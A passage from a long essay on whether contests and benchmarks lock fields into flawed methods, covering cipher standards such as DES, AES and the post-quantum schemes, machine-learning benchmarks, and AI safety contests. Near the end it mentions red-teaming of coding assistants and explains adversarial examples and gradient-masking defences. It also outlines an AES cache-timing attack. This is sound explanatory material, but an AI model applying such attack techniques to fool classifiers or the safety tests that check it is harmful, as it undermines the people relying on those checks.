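| SHA-3 | 2008–2012 | 51, 14, 5, 1 |
| NIST post-quantum | from 2017 | 69, 26, 15, 4 |

### The short key in DES

The selection of DES was hardly a contest. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, asked for encryption methods and got a disappointing response. It eventually chose a modified version of Lucifer, an IBM cipher.

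A DES key has 56 bits, so an attacker who tries every key needs at most 2⁵⁶ attempts, or about 72 million billion. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, wanted the key to be short. According to an internal history that the agency later had to release, it tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. A 64-bit key would have taken 256 times as long to find.

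The NSA wanted a cipher that would resist everything except a massive search through the keys. Its staff also saw lock-in as an advantage, because they thought "a single, influential algorithm might drive out competitors" and leave the agency fewer systems to worry about. IBM and the NSA publicly denied at the time that the agency had controlled the design. Some of the agency's influence was helpful, since it worked with IBM to strengthen the cipher against attacks other than key search.

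At a government workshop in 1976, the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie proposed a version of DES with a longer key. Representatives of two electronics companies objected that it might delay manufacturing by one to two years. Bernstein gives good reasons to think such a delay would have mattered little. Of the DES products listed in one later study, 93% dated from 1980 or after, and IBM had reportedly developed a viable chip before March 1975.

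The Bureau expected DES to last ten to fifteen years, but NIST did not withdraw it until 2005. By 1998 a purpose-built machine could find a DES key in a few days. Bernstein argues that repeated denials of this weakness delayed stronger ciphers for decades.

DES therefore looks like third-degree path dependence, the avoidable kind that Liebowitz and Margolis consider rare. Somebody had proposed a better version before the government approved the standard, and adopting it would probably have meant a short delay. The NSA, however, did not see the short key as a mistake.

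### The timing leak in AES

The contest for DES's successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), was far more open. NIST accepted 15 candidate ciphers, narrowed them to five and chose Rijndael, designed by two Belgian cryptographers.

Serpent was generally considered the runner-up to Rijndael. Both ciphers scramble data in repeated rounds, and a cipher's security margin is how many more rounds it has than known attacks can break. NIST judged Rijndael's margin "adequate" and Serpent's "high", and criticized Serpent only for its performance.

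The performance figures were unreliable, however. An early comparison on a Pentium processor gave 1,276 cycles per block of data for Rijndael and 1,800 for Serpent. Better programs for similar processors brought these down to 320 and 800. NIST declined to list the fastest Serpent programs, partly because finding them had taken 1,000 hours of computer searching. Bernstein points out that this is very little computing for a cipher that the whole internet might use. The contest partly measured how much effort programmers had put into each entry by the deadline.

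Rijndael was fast on ordinary processors because programs could replace much of its arithmetic with lookups in tables prepared in advance. NIST and Rijndael's designers wrongly claimed that these lookups were safe from timing attacks.

The leak starts at the beginning of the first round, when the program combines each byte of the message with a byte of the key using XOR, an operation that compares them bit by bit. The result determines which table entry the program reads. If the message byte is 5 and the key byte is 9, the program reads entry 12. The processor keeps recently used parts of memory in a small, fast store called a cache, so it reads some entries faster than others. The total time therefore depends slightly on the key.

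An attacker who knows the messages can time many encryptions and work out which entries the program probably read. XOR is easy to reverse, so someone who knows that message byte 5 led to entry 12 can calculate that the key byte is 9. In real attacks, the cache loads several neighbouring entries together and other activity adds noise, but the attacker can average out the noise over many measurements and guess the remaining bits.

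Extra rounds normally make a cipher harder to break, but they don't help here because the first round's lookups depend on the key in the same way however many rounds follow. Programmers have to remove the lookups or make them take the same time whatever the key. Many newer processors have built-in AES instructions that don't use the tables.

The tables that made Rijndael fast in software also leaked information through timing, which is awkward for the contest. Fast Serpent programs used simple logical operations instead. NIST had considered timing attacks, so informed people could have identified this danger at the time, and trials on real machines might have exposed it. Bernstein wrote in 2024 that timing attacks on AES software were still causing security problems.

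The cipher itself has held up much better. A threat model states what an attacker is assumed to know and be able to do. In the usual one for ciphers like AES, the attacker can choose messages and see the encrypted results, but cannot time the computer. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that an AI system, working under this model, had made the best known attack on a weakened AES, with seven of its ten rounds, 200 to 800 times faster. The improved attack still needs about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which is far from practical, and it does not break the full cipher.

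### Phones that went without encryption

A secure default can also leave people unprotected if it is too slow for their equipment. From 2015 Google required Android devices to encrypt their storage, but exempted those that could process no more than about 50 megabytes a second with AES. The ARM Cortex-A7 processor reached only about 20, and chips of this type had powered more than a billion smartphones.

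In 2019 Google introduced Adiantum, a storage cipher that reached 112 megabytes a second on the same processor. It uses ChaCha, a relative of Salsa20, which eSTREAM had selected in 2008. Bernstein designed both ChaCha and Salsa20, so he has an interest in the example, but the speeds come from Google.

For four years, the requirement did not cover many of the cheapest phones, although a fast type of cipher had been public for much longer. Engineers could not just swap one cipher for the other, because encrypted data in storage has to fit in the same space as the original. This gap in coverage is still a drawback of relying on a single default, and it would not show up in a count of broken ciphers.

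### SHA-3 and eSTREAM

SHA-3, like MD5, is a hash function, which makes fingerprints of files. NIST wanted it to be at least as secure as its predecessor, SHA-2, and more efficient. The largest version therefore had to make an attacker do about 2⁵¹² operations to find a file that matches a given fingerprint. Nobody could do even 2²⁵⁶ operations, the square root of that number. Bernstein calls the target useless and argues that it made SHA-3 considerably larger and slower than necessary. Users complained about the speed, and adoption was slow.

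He considers this a security failure if people used something weak instead, or nothing at all. That is doubtful, because most could stay with SHA-2, which had no known practical break. NIST also valued the winner for working on completely different principles from SHA-2, so even a little-used SHA-3 is useful as a backup.

eSTREAM chose stream ciphers, which encrypt data as a continuous flow. Some of its eight winners were for fast software and others for small, cheap hardware. Researchers needed only 13 megabytes of output to break F-FCSR, the winner that eSTREAM later dropped. In the second round, the organisers had singled out ten ciphers for extra study, and F-FCSR was not among them. It may have lasted so long partly because fewer people were attacking it.

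Dropping F-FCSR still left seven ciphers, so the failure did little damage. If F-FCSR had been the only winner, the contest would have had to start again.

The committee also chose a version of Salsa20 with 12 rounds because it was fast and seemed to have a comfortable security margin. Bernstein had recommended 20. Nobody has shown that the committee was wrong, but it gave up some security margin for speed, much as NIST had done with Rijndael.

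### Would another method have worked better?

Bernstein, who makes most of these criticisms, does not want to abolish contests. He writes that he can think of "many more failures" among algorithms chosen without contests.

Some flawed cryptographic methods, such as MD5, came into use without a contest. NIST also held no contest before standardizing Dual EC DRBG, a random-number generator that many cryptographers believe contains an NSA back door. In 2014, a committee of advisers reviewed NIST's procedures and strongly encouraged it to use open competitions where appropriate.

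Bernstein's remark doesn't compare failure rates, since far more algorithms come into use without a contest than with one. Contests also attract some weak designs that nobody would otherwise have proposed, but they expose many flaws before anyone depends on the methods. Some of the AES entries that researchers quickly broke might have ended up in products if nobody had been invited to attack them.

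The history of DES also supports openness. IBM and the NSA settled its key length in private talks, and outsiders objected to it almost as soon as they could comment. But openness is not enough, because NIST accepted a false claim about AES timing even though it appeared in public documents.

### The post-quantum contest

NIST's post-quantum contest is for key encapsulation methods, which let two computers agree on a secret key, and digital signature methods, which prove who sent a message.

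In July 2022 NIST chose four winners and kept four other methods for a fourth round of study, including SIKE, a key-encapsulation method that uses maps between elliptic curves. NIST liked its small keys. The underlying design dated from 2011, and an advertisement for it used the phrase "a decade unscathed". Google and Cloudflare had already tried it in a large experiment.

Within weeks, two groups of researchers had independently broken SIKE. One attack took about an hour on a laptop. A later version took 11 seconds to break SIKE's largest keys, which were supposed to require 2²⁵⁶ operations to break. To agree on a key, SIKE's users had to exchange extra information about their secrets, and the attacks exploited it. The attacks do not seem to work against an older system that uses the same kind of maps.

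NIST had not standardized SIKE when it was broken, so its caution helped. But SIKE had survived three rounds and more than a decade of public study, which shows that a long unbroken record is weak evidence of security when few people understand the mathematics well enough to attack it.

NIST's *PQC Standardization Process* (2017) lists the entries behind the three standards of August 2024:

- **ML-KEM**, for key encapsulation, comes from Kyber and uses structured lattices.
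- **ML-DSA**, for signatures, comes from Dilithium and also uses structured lattices.
- **SLH-DSA**, for signatures, comes from SPHINCS+ and uses hash functions.

The fourth winner, a lattice signature method called Falcon, was still waiting for its standard in 2026.

ML-KEM spread quickly. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) reports that most web servers and browsers support it and that Signal and iMessage use it. Signature methods are spreading more slowly because they are less urgent. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once a quantum computer exists, but can't use that computer to forge a signature in the past.

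ML-KEM has no finished backup. In March 2025 NIST chose HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes instead of lattices, as the backup. NIST's *HQC Announced as a 4th Round Selection* said the final standard would be ready in about two years, and the agency expected to release a draft in about one. The draft seems to be late. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) points out that NIST's October 2026 transition report still lists HQC as under development, and that NIST has no current plans for another key-exchange backup.

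*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) identifies the older methods that organizations need to replace and the standards that should replace them. It supports a presidential order for federal agencies to move their most sensitive systems first. The government has also brought its own deadline forward from 2035 to 2030, according to *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026).

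SLH-DSA is already a standard for signatures that does not rely on lattices, but its signatures take up 7,856 to 49,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 to 4,627 for ML-DSA. In 2022 NIST opened a second contest, mainly to find general-purpose signatures that do not use structured lattices. It received 50 submissions and accepted 40. In May 2026, NIST announced the remaining candidates in *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round* and allowed about two years for the next phase.

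HAWK, one of the nine, lasted less than three more months. It was the only lattice method left, and NIST had kept it for its strong performance while encouraging further analysis of its security. Earlier researchers had shown that a certain hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice would make an attack much easier, but nobody knew how to find one until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did. Discovering and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing.

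The Hacker News (2026) reports that an attack reduced the estimated work to break HAWK-512 from 2¹⁵⁰ operations to 2¹⁰⁸. Breaking it is still impractical, but HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK on July 29. They could have restored the security by doubling the size of the parameters, but HAWK would then have lost the advantages that made it competitive.

The contest worked as intended here, because nobody was using HAWK yet. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* lists eight remaining candidates. Four belong to the same mathematical family, so a single new attack could still eliminate several at once.

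### What the lattice results weaken

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on structured lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and lattice encryption relies on certain points in it being hard to find. A structured lattice follows an algebraic pattern that allows smaller keys and faster software. The new attack uses this pattern, which the most practical earlier attacks ignore.

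Two numbers describe the lattices in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The degree, n, is the size of each structured block, and the rank, k, reflects the number of blocks. CIRG gives the new attack's running time as roughly n^(c × log n), where c depends on k. With base-2 logarithms, that equals 2^(c × (log n)²). This grows much more slowly with n than an exponential such as 2ⁿ, so the new attack is faster than an exponential-time attack when n is large enough.

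As a rough illustration, suppose c is 20 and an older attack takes 2 to the power n/2 operations. Both figures are invented, but with them the new attack would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations at n = 256, in line with CIRG's estimate for the smallest versions of the standards.

| Degree n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2²⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |
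| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2³³⁸⁰ |
| 16,384 | 2⁸¹⁹² | 2³⁹²⁰ |

In this example, the new attack is far slower than the old one when n is small and becomes faster somewhere between n = 4,096 and n = 8,192. ML-KEM and ML-DSA never reach that range because they keep n at 256 and raise k to reach higher security levels. A larger k makes c larger, which slows the attack.

The attack therefore weakens a theoretical assumption about how quickly security grows with n against a quantum computer. It does not make ML-KEM or ML-DSA easier to break at the sizes people use, because older attacks still need far less computation, and even those are impractical. Falcon uses similar lattices, with a degree of 512 or 1,024, and Ryan says the strength of all three needs reassessment.

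Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers, though CIRG mentions separate recent work that slightly speeds up such attacks on structured lattices in theory. Anthropic also found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them. The attack does not apply to SLH-DSA and HQC because they don't use lattices.

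The worry is that somebody will improve the attack. If c fell from 20 to 1 in the example, the attack at n = 256 would need only 2⁶⁴ operations, which a large quantum computer might manage. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who also thinks the practical effect may depend on whether anyone can improve how the number of operations grows with rank. Nobody knows whether that is possible. Anthropic said the result had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards, though they could still be safe today.

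The results also make NIST's earlier decision to put off standardizing Frodo look more questionable. Frodo, a key-encapsulation method in NIST's contest, uses unstructured lattices. NIST praised its conservative design but said a standard "can likely wait", because each key exchange required about 20,000 bytes of data and close to two million processor cycles. Bernstein notes that two million cycles is about a millisecond. The amount of data is a more serious objection, at least for busy servers and small devices, but a standard for Frodo would have given cautious users an alternative by now.

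CIRG advised standardizing more diverse designs, even less efficient ones, which would reverse that preference. It also told organizations to use the highest security level each application can support, which for ML-KEM means a higher rank.

In its December 3 statement of confidence in the standards, NIST asked organizations to move their high-risk systems first. It also said that AI is improving so quickly that cryptographers should reconsider how long the older methods will remain adequate, and it plans to retire those methods sooner.

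Dustin Moody, who leads the work at NIST, told Johnson that every round of evaluation had removed at least one algorithm because of newly discovered flaws. NIST rightly presents this long vetting as a reason for confidence, since the surviving methods have faced attacks that defeated others. But researchers have yet to complete a round without finding new flaws. For now, an organization that follows NIST's advice on key exchange will install ML-KEM, the only post-quantum standard NIST has finished for that purpose.

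## Did benchmarks lock machine learning into one approach?

Machine learning has no body like NIST that picks a winner and publishes it as a standard. Researchers adopt a method because it scored well and the code is free, and they can drop it just as easily. Lock-in should therefore be rare, but most of the field now works on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, and some critics blame the habit of judging every method by its benchmark score.

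### Why DARPA started testing

In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for "turning water into gasoline". *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history based partly on 45 interviews, argues that his criticism largely ended interest in funding computer research on language until 1986. In other parts of AI, the US military's research agency, DARPA, gave leading laboratories large grants with few conditions. Its officials often could not judge the work, so they watched how nervous a speaker looked and how other grant-holders reacted.

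In 1985 a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, proposed a contest for a grant. Teams would run their programs on recordings the programs had never processed, and the team whose program transcribed the most words correctly would win. Every team would have to share its methods. Sears's colleague Charles Wayne organised the first contest in 1987, between a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University and a hidden Markov model from the company BBN. A hidden Markov model uses probabilities learned from earlier recordings to pick the most likely words. Linguists had dismissed the technique as "dumb engineering", but it won narrowly in 1987 and decisively in 1988, when five more teams took part.

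According to a talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (2011), DARPA began these tests to protect itself against fraud and found that they also helped researchers communicate. Teams could compare results directly because they used the same data, and they could work faster. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers went from updating results twice a year to testing their programs every hour. Funders could see whether scores were rising, and a newcomer with a good program no longer had to win a theoretical argument first.

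The tests probably deserve only part of the credit. A summary of DARPA's language research in the magazine of AAAI, the main American society for AI, also mentions strong multiyear funding, larger datasets and faster computers.

### The monoculture argument

Shared tests spread from speech to other parts of AI during the 1990s, and major conferences came to expect a record score from most new methods. Koch and Peterson argue that this made the field very productive but narrow. The field judged methods almost entirely on accuracy, at the expense of other qualities such as simplicity, low cost and being easy to explain. The safest way for a researcher to get a record score was to make a small improvement to the leading method.

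To measure the narrowing, Koch and Peterson searched 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading AI venues for keywords related to five approaches. They then estimated how quickly papers on each approach were appearing. In 2013 the rate for deep learning shot up, while the others stayed roughly flat.

Koch and Peterson write that the other approaches "effectively faded away". These approaches did make up a shrinking share of a rapidly growing field, but researchers were still publishing about as many papers on them as before.

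The timing also makes it hard to blame benchmarks alone. For 25 years after the first DARPA contest, several families of methods were popular at different times, including decision trees, Bayesian models and support vector machines, which separate categories with the widest possible boundary. Koch and Peterson explain that reviewers and theorists still rewarded other qualities, and that slow computers kept the methods similar in accuracy. Benchmarks narrowed the field only once one family could make much better use of faster computers and more data.

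A later version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a "symbiosis" between benchmarks and deep learning. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and large neural networks were unusually accurate. The networks were also hard to understand, which made them harder to judge in other ways, so researchers relied even more on benchmarks. This explanation fits the timing better, but it is hard to test because nobody can observe how the 2010s would have gone if researchers had judged methods differently.

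### Four winners after their contests

If benchmarks lock users into individual methods, famous winners are a good place to look for it.

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error rate of about 15% when allowed five guesses per image, against 26% for the runner-up. Its design closely resembled that of LeNet, a network from 1989, but it was far larger, with eight layers and 60 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) compared with LeNet's three layers and 10,000 parameters. Training on graphics cards made that size practical. Other researchers could download the code and adapt the trained network to new image tasks.

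As with Harrison's watch, the general idea behind AlexNet lasted much longer than the winning version. Researchers soon replaced AlexNet with deeper networks, and by 2019 it ranked near the bottom of a comparison of more than 60 image classifiers. Since 2020, researchers have often replaced the deeper networks with transformers, a design that first succeeded with text.

U-Net has lasted better. Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox introduced it in *U-Net* (2015) for outlining cells in microscope images. The first half of the network repeatedly shrinks the image to identify what it contains, and the second half enlarges the result to show where each thing is. Shortcuts copy fine detail from the first half to the second. U-Net won two categories of a cell-tracking contest in 2015 by large margins, despite training on only a few dozen partly labelled images. Researchers then used it on hospital scans,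 which were not part of its first contests. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) write in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* that U-Net's design later became the core of many image generators.

Many papers have claimed that transformers or other newer designs outline organs and tumours better than U-Net. Isensee and colleagues, who maintain the popular U-Net package nnU-Net, tested several of these claims in *nnU-Net Revisited* (2024). When they gave U-Net comparable computing power and careful settings, most of the claimed improvements disappeared. This suggests that U-Net is still popular because it works. However, Isensee and colleagues were testing rivals to their own software, and Lotfi and colleagues point out that established methods in general benefit from years of tuning that researchers have to repeat for a new one.

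The third winner, XGBoost, is a program for making predictions from tables, such as a bank's customer records. It builds many small decision trees one after another, and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. It became popular through Kaggle, a website where companies and others post data and often pay for the best predictions. In *XGBoost* (2016), its creators Chen and Guestrin report that 17 of the 29 winning solutions described on Kaggle's blog in 2015 used it. The program was free and ran quickly on ordinary computers.

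XGBoost soon had close rivals in Microsoft's LightGBM and Yandex's CatBoost, which also use gradient-boosted decision trees. A programmer can often switch between them by changing a few lines of code. Neural networks took longer to compete. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) found that trees still did better on medium-sized tables, with around 10,000 rows. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) reported that a neural network, TabPFN, beat well-tuned trees on tables up to about that size. Machine learning did not settle entirely on deep learning, since XGBoost stayed popular for years where it gave better results.

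Netflix never put the winning entry of the Netflix Prize into service. In 2006 it offered $1 million to whoever could predict its customers' film ratings with 10% less error than its own system. Entrants had about 100 million past ratings to learn from. The score was the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error and so counts large mistakes heavily. Netflix's system scored 0.9525. In 2009 three teams that had merged won with 0.8567 by blending hundreds of models.

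Two Netflix engineers, Amatriain and Basilico, explained in *Netflix Recommendations* (2012) that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work needed to run the blend. By then the company had moved from mailing DVDs to streaming, where it could learn from what people watched. Netflix did use two simpler methods from a 2007 interim prize, after adapting them to handle more than five billion ratings and the new ones customers kept adding. One was matrix factorization, which describes each film and viewer by a short list of numbers and predicts a high rating when the lists match well. It became a default in recommendation research, although neural networks have since replaced it in many large systems.

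None of the four cases meets the test for premature lock-in, because users could easily switch to another method. Netflix avoided a bad choice by weighing the winner's score against the resources needed to run it. The cases don't show whether the field is locked in to something broader than a single method.

### Did researchers just learn the test?

Another explanation for deep learning's success is that researchers tuned their networks to the same test sets for years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building the new ImageNet test described earlier. They took photographs from the same website and period as the originals and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions.

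To find out why every model scored lower on the new test, they split the difference between a model's old and new error rates into three parts:

E(old test) − E(new test) = [E(old test) − E(old source)] + [E(old source) − E(new source)] + [E(new source) − E(new test)]

E(old source) is the error rate a model would have on an unlimited supply of images like those in the old test, and E(new source) is its error rate on an unlimited supply like those in the new test. The first bracket measures how far researchers had adapted the model to the particular images in the old test. The second measures how much harder the new images were in general, and the third measures sampling error in the new test. With 10,000 new images, sampling error could account for only about one percentage point.

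If adaptation were the main cause, newer models should have lost more accuracy than older ones, because their designers had seen more results from the old test. In fact newer models lost slightly less, as these examples show:

| Model | Accuracy on old test | Accuracy on new test | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
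| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

PNASNet's lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points to 28.2 on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that these images were slightly harder, and they could almost reproduce the old scores by choosing only the easiest ones. AlexNet still easily beat Fisher vectors, the best approach before neural networks. The size of that gap is less reliable because Recht and colleagues had to write their own version of Fisher vectors, which scored well below the published results.

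Kaggle offers a broader check. It splits each contest's test cases into a public part, whose scores entrants see during the contest, and a private part that decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) studied 120 contests and focused on the 34 scored by accuracy. Public and private scores matched closely in all but one of these 34, where the organisers had not split the cases fully at random.

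Two more contests had large gaps among the top tenth of submissions. One had data from only seven people, and the other had only 90 public test cases. In the remaining contests the gaps were small, typically under one percentage point, although many were too large to be pure chance.

Both studies are good evidence that contest winners were better at the task. But the Kaggle study covers only new cases from the same source, and ImageNet eventually became less useful for comparing the best models. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared models using a new set of human labels. Among weaker models, a higher ImageNet score reliably meant better agreement with the new labels, but the relationship weakened among the strongest models. Several models matched the new labels more often than ImageNet's own labels did, so a higher ImageNet score could mean that a model was reproducing errors in the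 original labels.

More importantly for lock-in, a method can win fairly and still crowd out alternatives that would have done better with more time and money.

### How hardware helps choose the winner

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary ideas by the end of the 1980s, but processors then could do only a few calculations at once. Graphics chips, developed for video games, could do many at once, which suited neural networks because they mostly do multiplications that can run at the same time. Hooker reports that Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats, and that a year later another team managed a comparable task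 with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Koch and Peterson similarly argue that AlexNet won because other kinds of model could not make as much use of graphics chips or huge datasets. An accuracy score increases this advantage because it doesn't include the cost of computing. Papers once commonly included learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples and favor methods that learn from little data. Tables that give only the final accuracy have largely replaced these curves.

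Lotfi and colleagues describe how researchers turned from neural networks to support vector machines in the late 1990s because support vector machines did better on the benchmarks of the time. Neural translation programs also existed by 1997 but began to beat other methods only around 2014. Both are examples of Arthur's slow starter, a technology that looks worse than its rivals at first but would improve more with use.

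Neural networks are evidence against permanent lock-in, because they returned to favor by winning benchmarks. More funding in 2000 might have brought their return forward, but perhaps not by much, since computers were still too slow. But hardware doesn't decide everything, as XGBoost did well for years on ordinary processors.

### The transformer objection

In 2017 Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* and showed that it beat the best earlier systems on two standard translation tests. Within a few years it had replaced the recurrent network as the usual design for language tasks. Such a quick change suggests that the field was not locked in to its earlier winners.

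This is a strong objection to claims about particular designs. It is a much weaker defence of the whole field, because laboratories could switch to transformers easily. They kept the same chips, most of the same software and the same basic training procedure, in which a network repeatedly adjusts its parameters to reduce its errors. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reviewed LeNet in 2022 and concluded that "not much has changed in 33 years on the macro level".

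The new transformer design also suited graphics chips better than recurrent networks did. A recurrent network reads a passage one word at a time, so doubling the text roughly doubles the work. A transformer compares every word with every other, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the work. But graphics chips can make many of those comparisons at once, which let companies train much larger models.

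The transformer has been the leading design for language models for most of a decade. Alternatives include Mamba (Gu and Dao, 2023), whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Some companies have released models that combine the two designs, such as AI21's Jamba in 2024, which suggests that engineers can still change the transformer piece by piece.

### Is deep learning itself locked in?

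Replacing deep learning would be much harder than replacing one network with another. Companies have bought chips for it, programmers have written software for it, and universities train students in it. Koch and Peterson report that Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion on AI research in 2022, while the US government spent about $6 billion. A principal scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power was the "path of least resistance", because it reliably improved scores and a new idea might not.

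Switching away from deep learning is expensive, and the alternatives have lost much of their share of research. But the case that deep learning became the default before anyone had tried it in real conditions is weak. AlexNet won a contest in classifying photographs, but researchers in speech and translation ran their own trials before they switched, and companies soon had products in use. Many of deep learning's drawbacks, such as its need for data and the difficulty of explaining its decisions, were also known early.

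Critics would also have to show that a better option was available. François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, told Koch and Peterson that larger models had been giving diminishing returns for years and that researchers would eventually have to explore new directions. Lotfi and colleagues, who are critical of benchmarks, report that models had largely saturated the leading benchmarks by mid-2026. But a prediction in the early 2020s that deep learning was about to stall would have been wrong. Deep learning's success doesn't prove that a rival with similar funding would have done worse, and no rival has had that funding, just as no rival to light-water reactors did.

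### The habit of keeping score

Researchers have kept using benchmarks to judge progress through several generations of methods. Hidden Markov models, support vector machines, deep networks and transformers all became prominent by winning on them. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe beating the best existing score as the main justification for a new method.

A researcher can't easily abandon this practice alone, for much the same reason that a railway couldn't change its gauge alone. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, complains that reviewers may reject a good idea because it lacks large benchmark results, and would prefer experiments designed to test an explanation. For example, one training technique blends pairs of images, on the theory that this makes the network behave more smoothly between examples. A small laboratory could test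 that, without beating any record, by gradually changing the blend and checking whether the network's output changes in a nearly straight line.

Researchers face a similar pressure when they choose datasets. Bernard Koch and three colleagues studied about 130 research communities, each working on one task, and found that these communities had concentrated on fewer datasets since 2015. Datasets created by about 12 institutions accounted for at least half of all use. Koch told AIhub in *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022) that researchers may use a well-known dataset even when they know of a more suitable one, because they need the legitimacy it gives their paper. He also stressed that the study had not measured whether any harm resulted.

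Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts most of the criticisms but calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Researchers put test sets on the internet, against statisticians' advice to keep them locked away, yet the rankings held up. In one study, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of messy web images as different from ImageNet as they could make it, except in size. They retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch and got the same ranking. Like Freiesleben and Zezulka, Hardt trusts a benchmark's rankings more than its absolute scores.

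He thinks this success may not continue with language models. Developers train them on huge amounts of internet text, so a weaker model may win because it was trained on more material like the test. Researchers can correct for this by giving every model the same practice material before the test. Benchmarks that combine many tasks are harder to fix, where adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order of the leaders. As models overtake the people who grade them, researchers increasingly use other models as judges, which tend to favour their own answers. Even with the best possible statistical correction, a judge that is no better than the model it grades saves at most half of the human grading.

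DARPA's first contests tested a practical task, turning speech into text. Raji and colleagues argue that researchers later stretched this procedure to cover vague abilities such as "language understanding", which no fixed set of questions can represent. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) finds that the benchmarks AI developers now highlight are often presented as tests of knowledge or reasoning in general but mostly contain science and mathematics. It argues that these benchmarks serve more as marketing than as measurement.

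The term "premature lock-in" therefore fits benchmarking better than it fits any of the methods that benchmarks selected. Benchmarks had a long, successful trial on narrow tasks, but the field then relied on them to judge general abilities without a comparable trial. The lock-in is only partial. Researchers regularly replace benchmarks that are no longer useful, and a major machine learning conference published criticisms by Lotfi and colleagues and by Diaz-Rodriguez in 2026. But some critics mainly want better benchmarks. *Position: Benchmarking Is Broken* (2025) calls for one unified, continually updated system with quality control, which could make cheating harder but would leave the field depending on even fewer tests.

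## Have AI safety methods been adopted after narrow tests?

So far, no AI safety method has clearly won a contest and then become common practice in deployed AI products. The danger that a contest will lock developers into a flawed safety method is therefore an inference. Each step has happened, but apparently not all to the same method.

Contests for AI safety methods exist. In the *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025), five university teams built safe coding assistants and five others tried to make them misbehave. A University of Illinois team won among the defenders, according to ACTION, a research institute with two members on the team. The team's methods have had little time to spread. The closest example of a contest-winning safety method becoming an industry standard is TRADES, which makes image classifiers harder to fool. It was behind the winning entry in a 2018 contest and became a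 default, but only among researchers.

### Image classifiers and small pixel changes

An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. In the standard threat model, the attacker knows everything about the classifier and may change every pixel, but only a little. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets the usual limit for CIFAR-10, a popular collection of small photographs in ten categories. The attacker may raise or lower each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, by at most 8.

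A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of pictures it labels correctly no matter which permitted change an attacker makes. Nobody can check every change, because a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values and each could take up to 17 different values within the limit. Researchers instead run an attack and measure the share of pictures the classifier still labels correctly. That share is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might cause more errors.

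Many published defences looked strong because they were tested against weak attacks. The usual attacks follow the gradient, which indicates how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. A defence can hide the gradient without fixing the classifier's mistakes. If a program rounds off pixel values before classifying a picture, most tiny changes have no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack can't use it. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can work around it. Defences that added randomness, or that solved a small optimization problem for each picture, often disrupted the standard attacks in similar ways.

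Croce and colleagues counted more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples and wrote that it was often unclear which defences worked. Some inventors had tried to design attacks against their own defences, but other researchers still broke many of these defences. Inventors have a conflict of interest when they test their own defences, because a successful attack would ruin their result.

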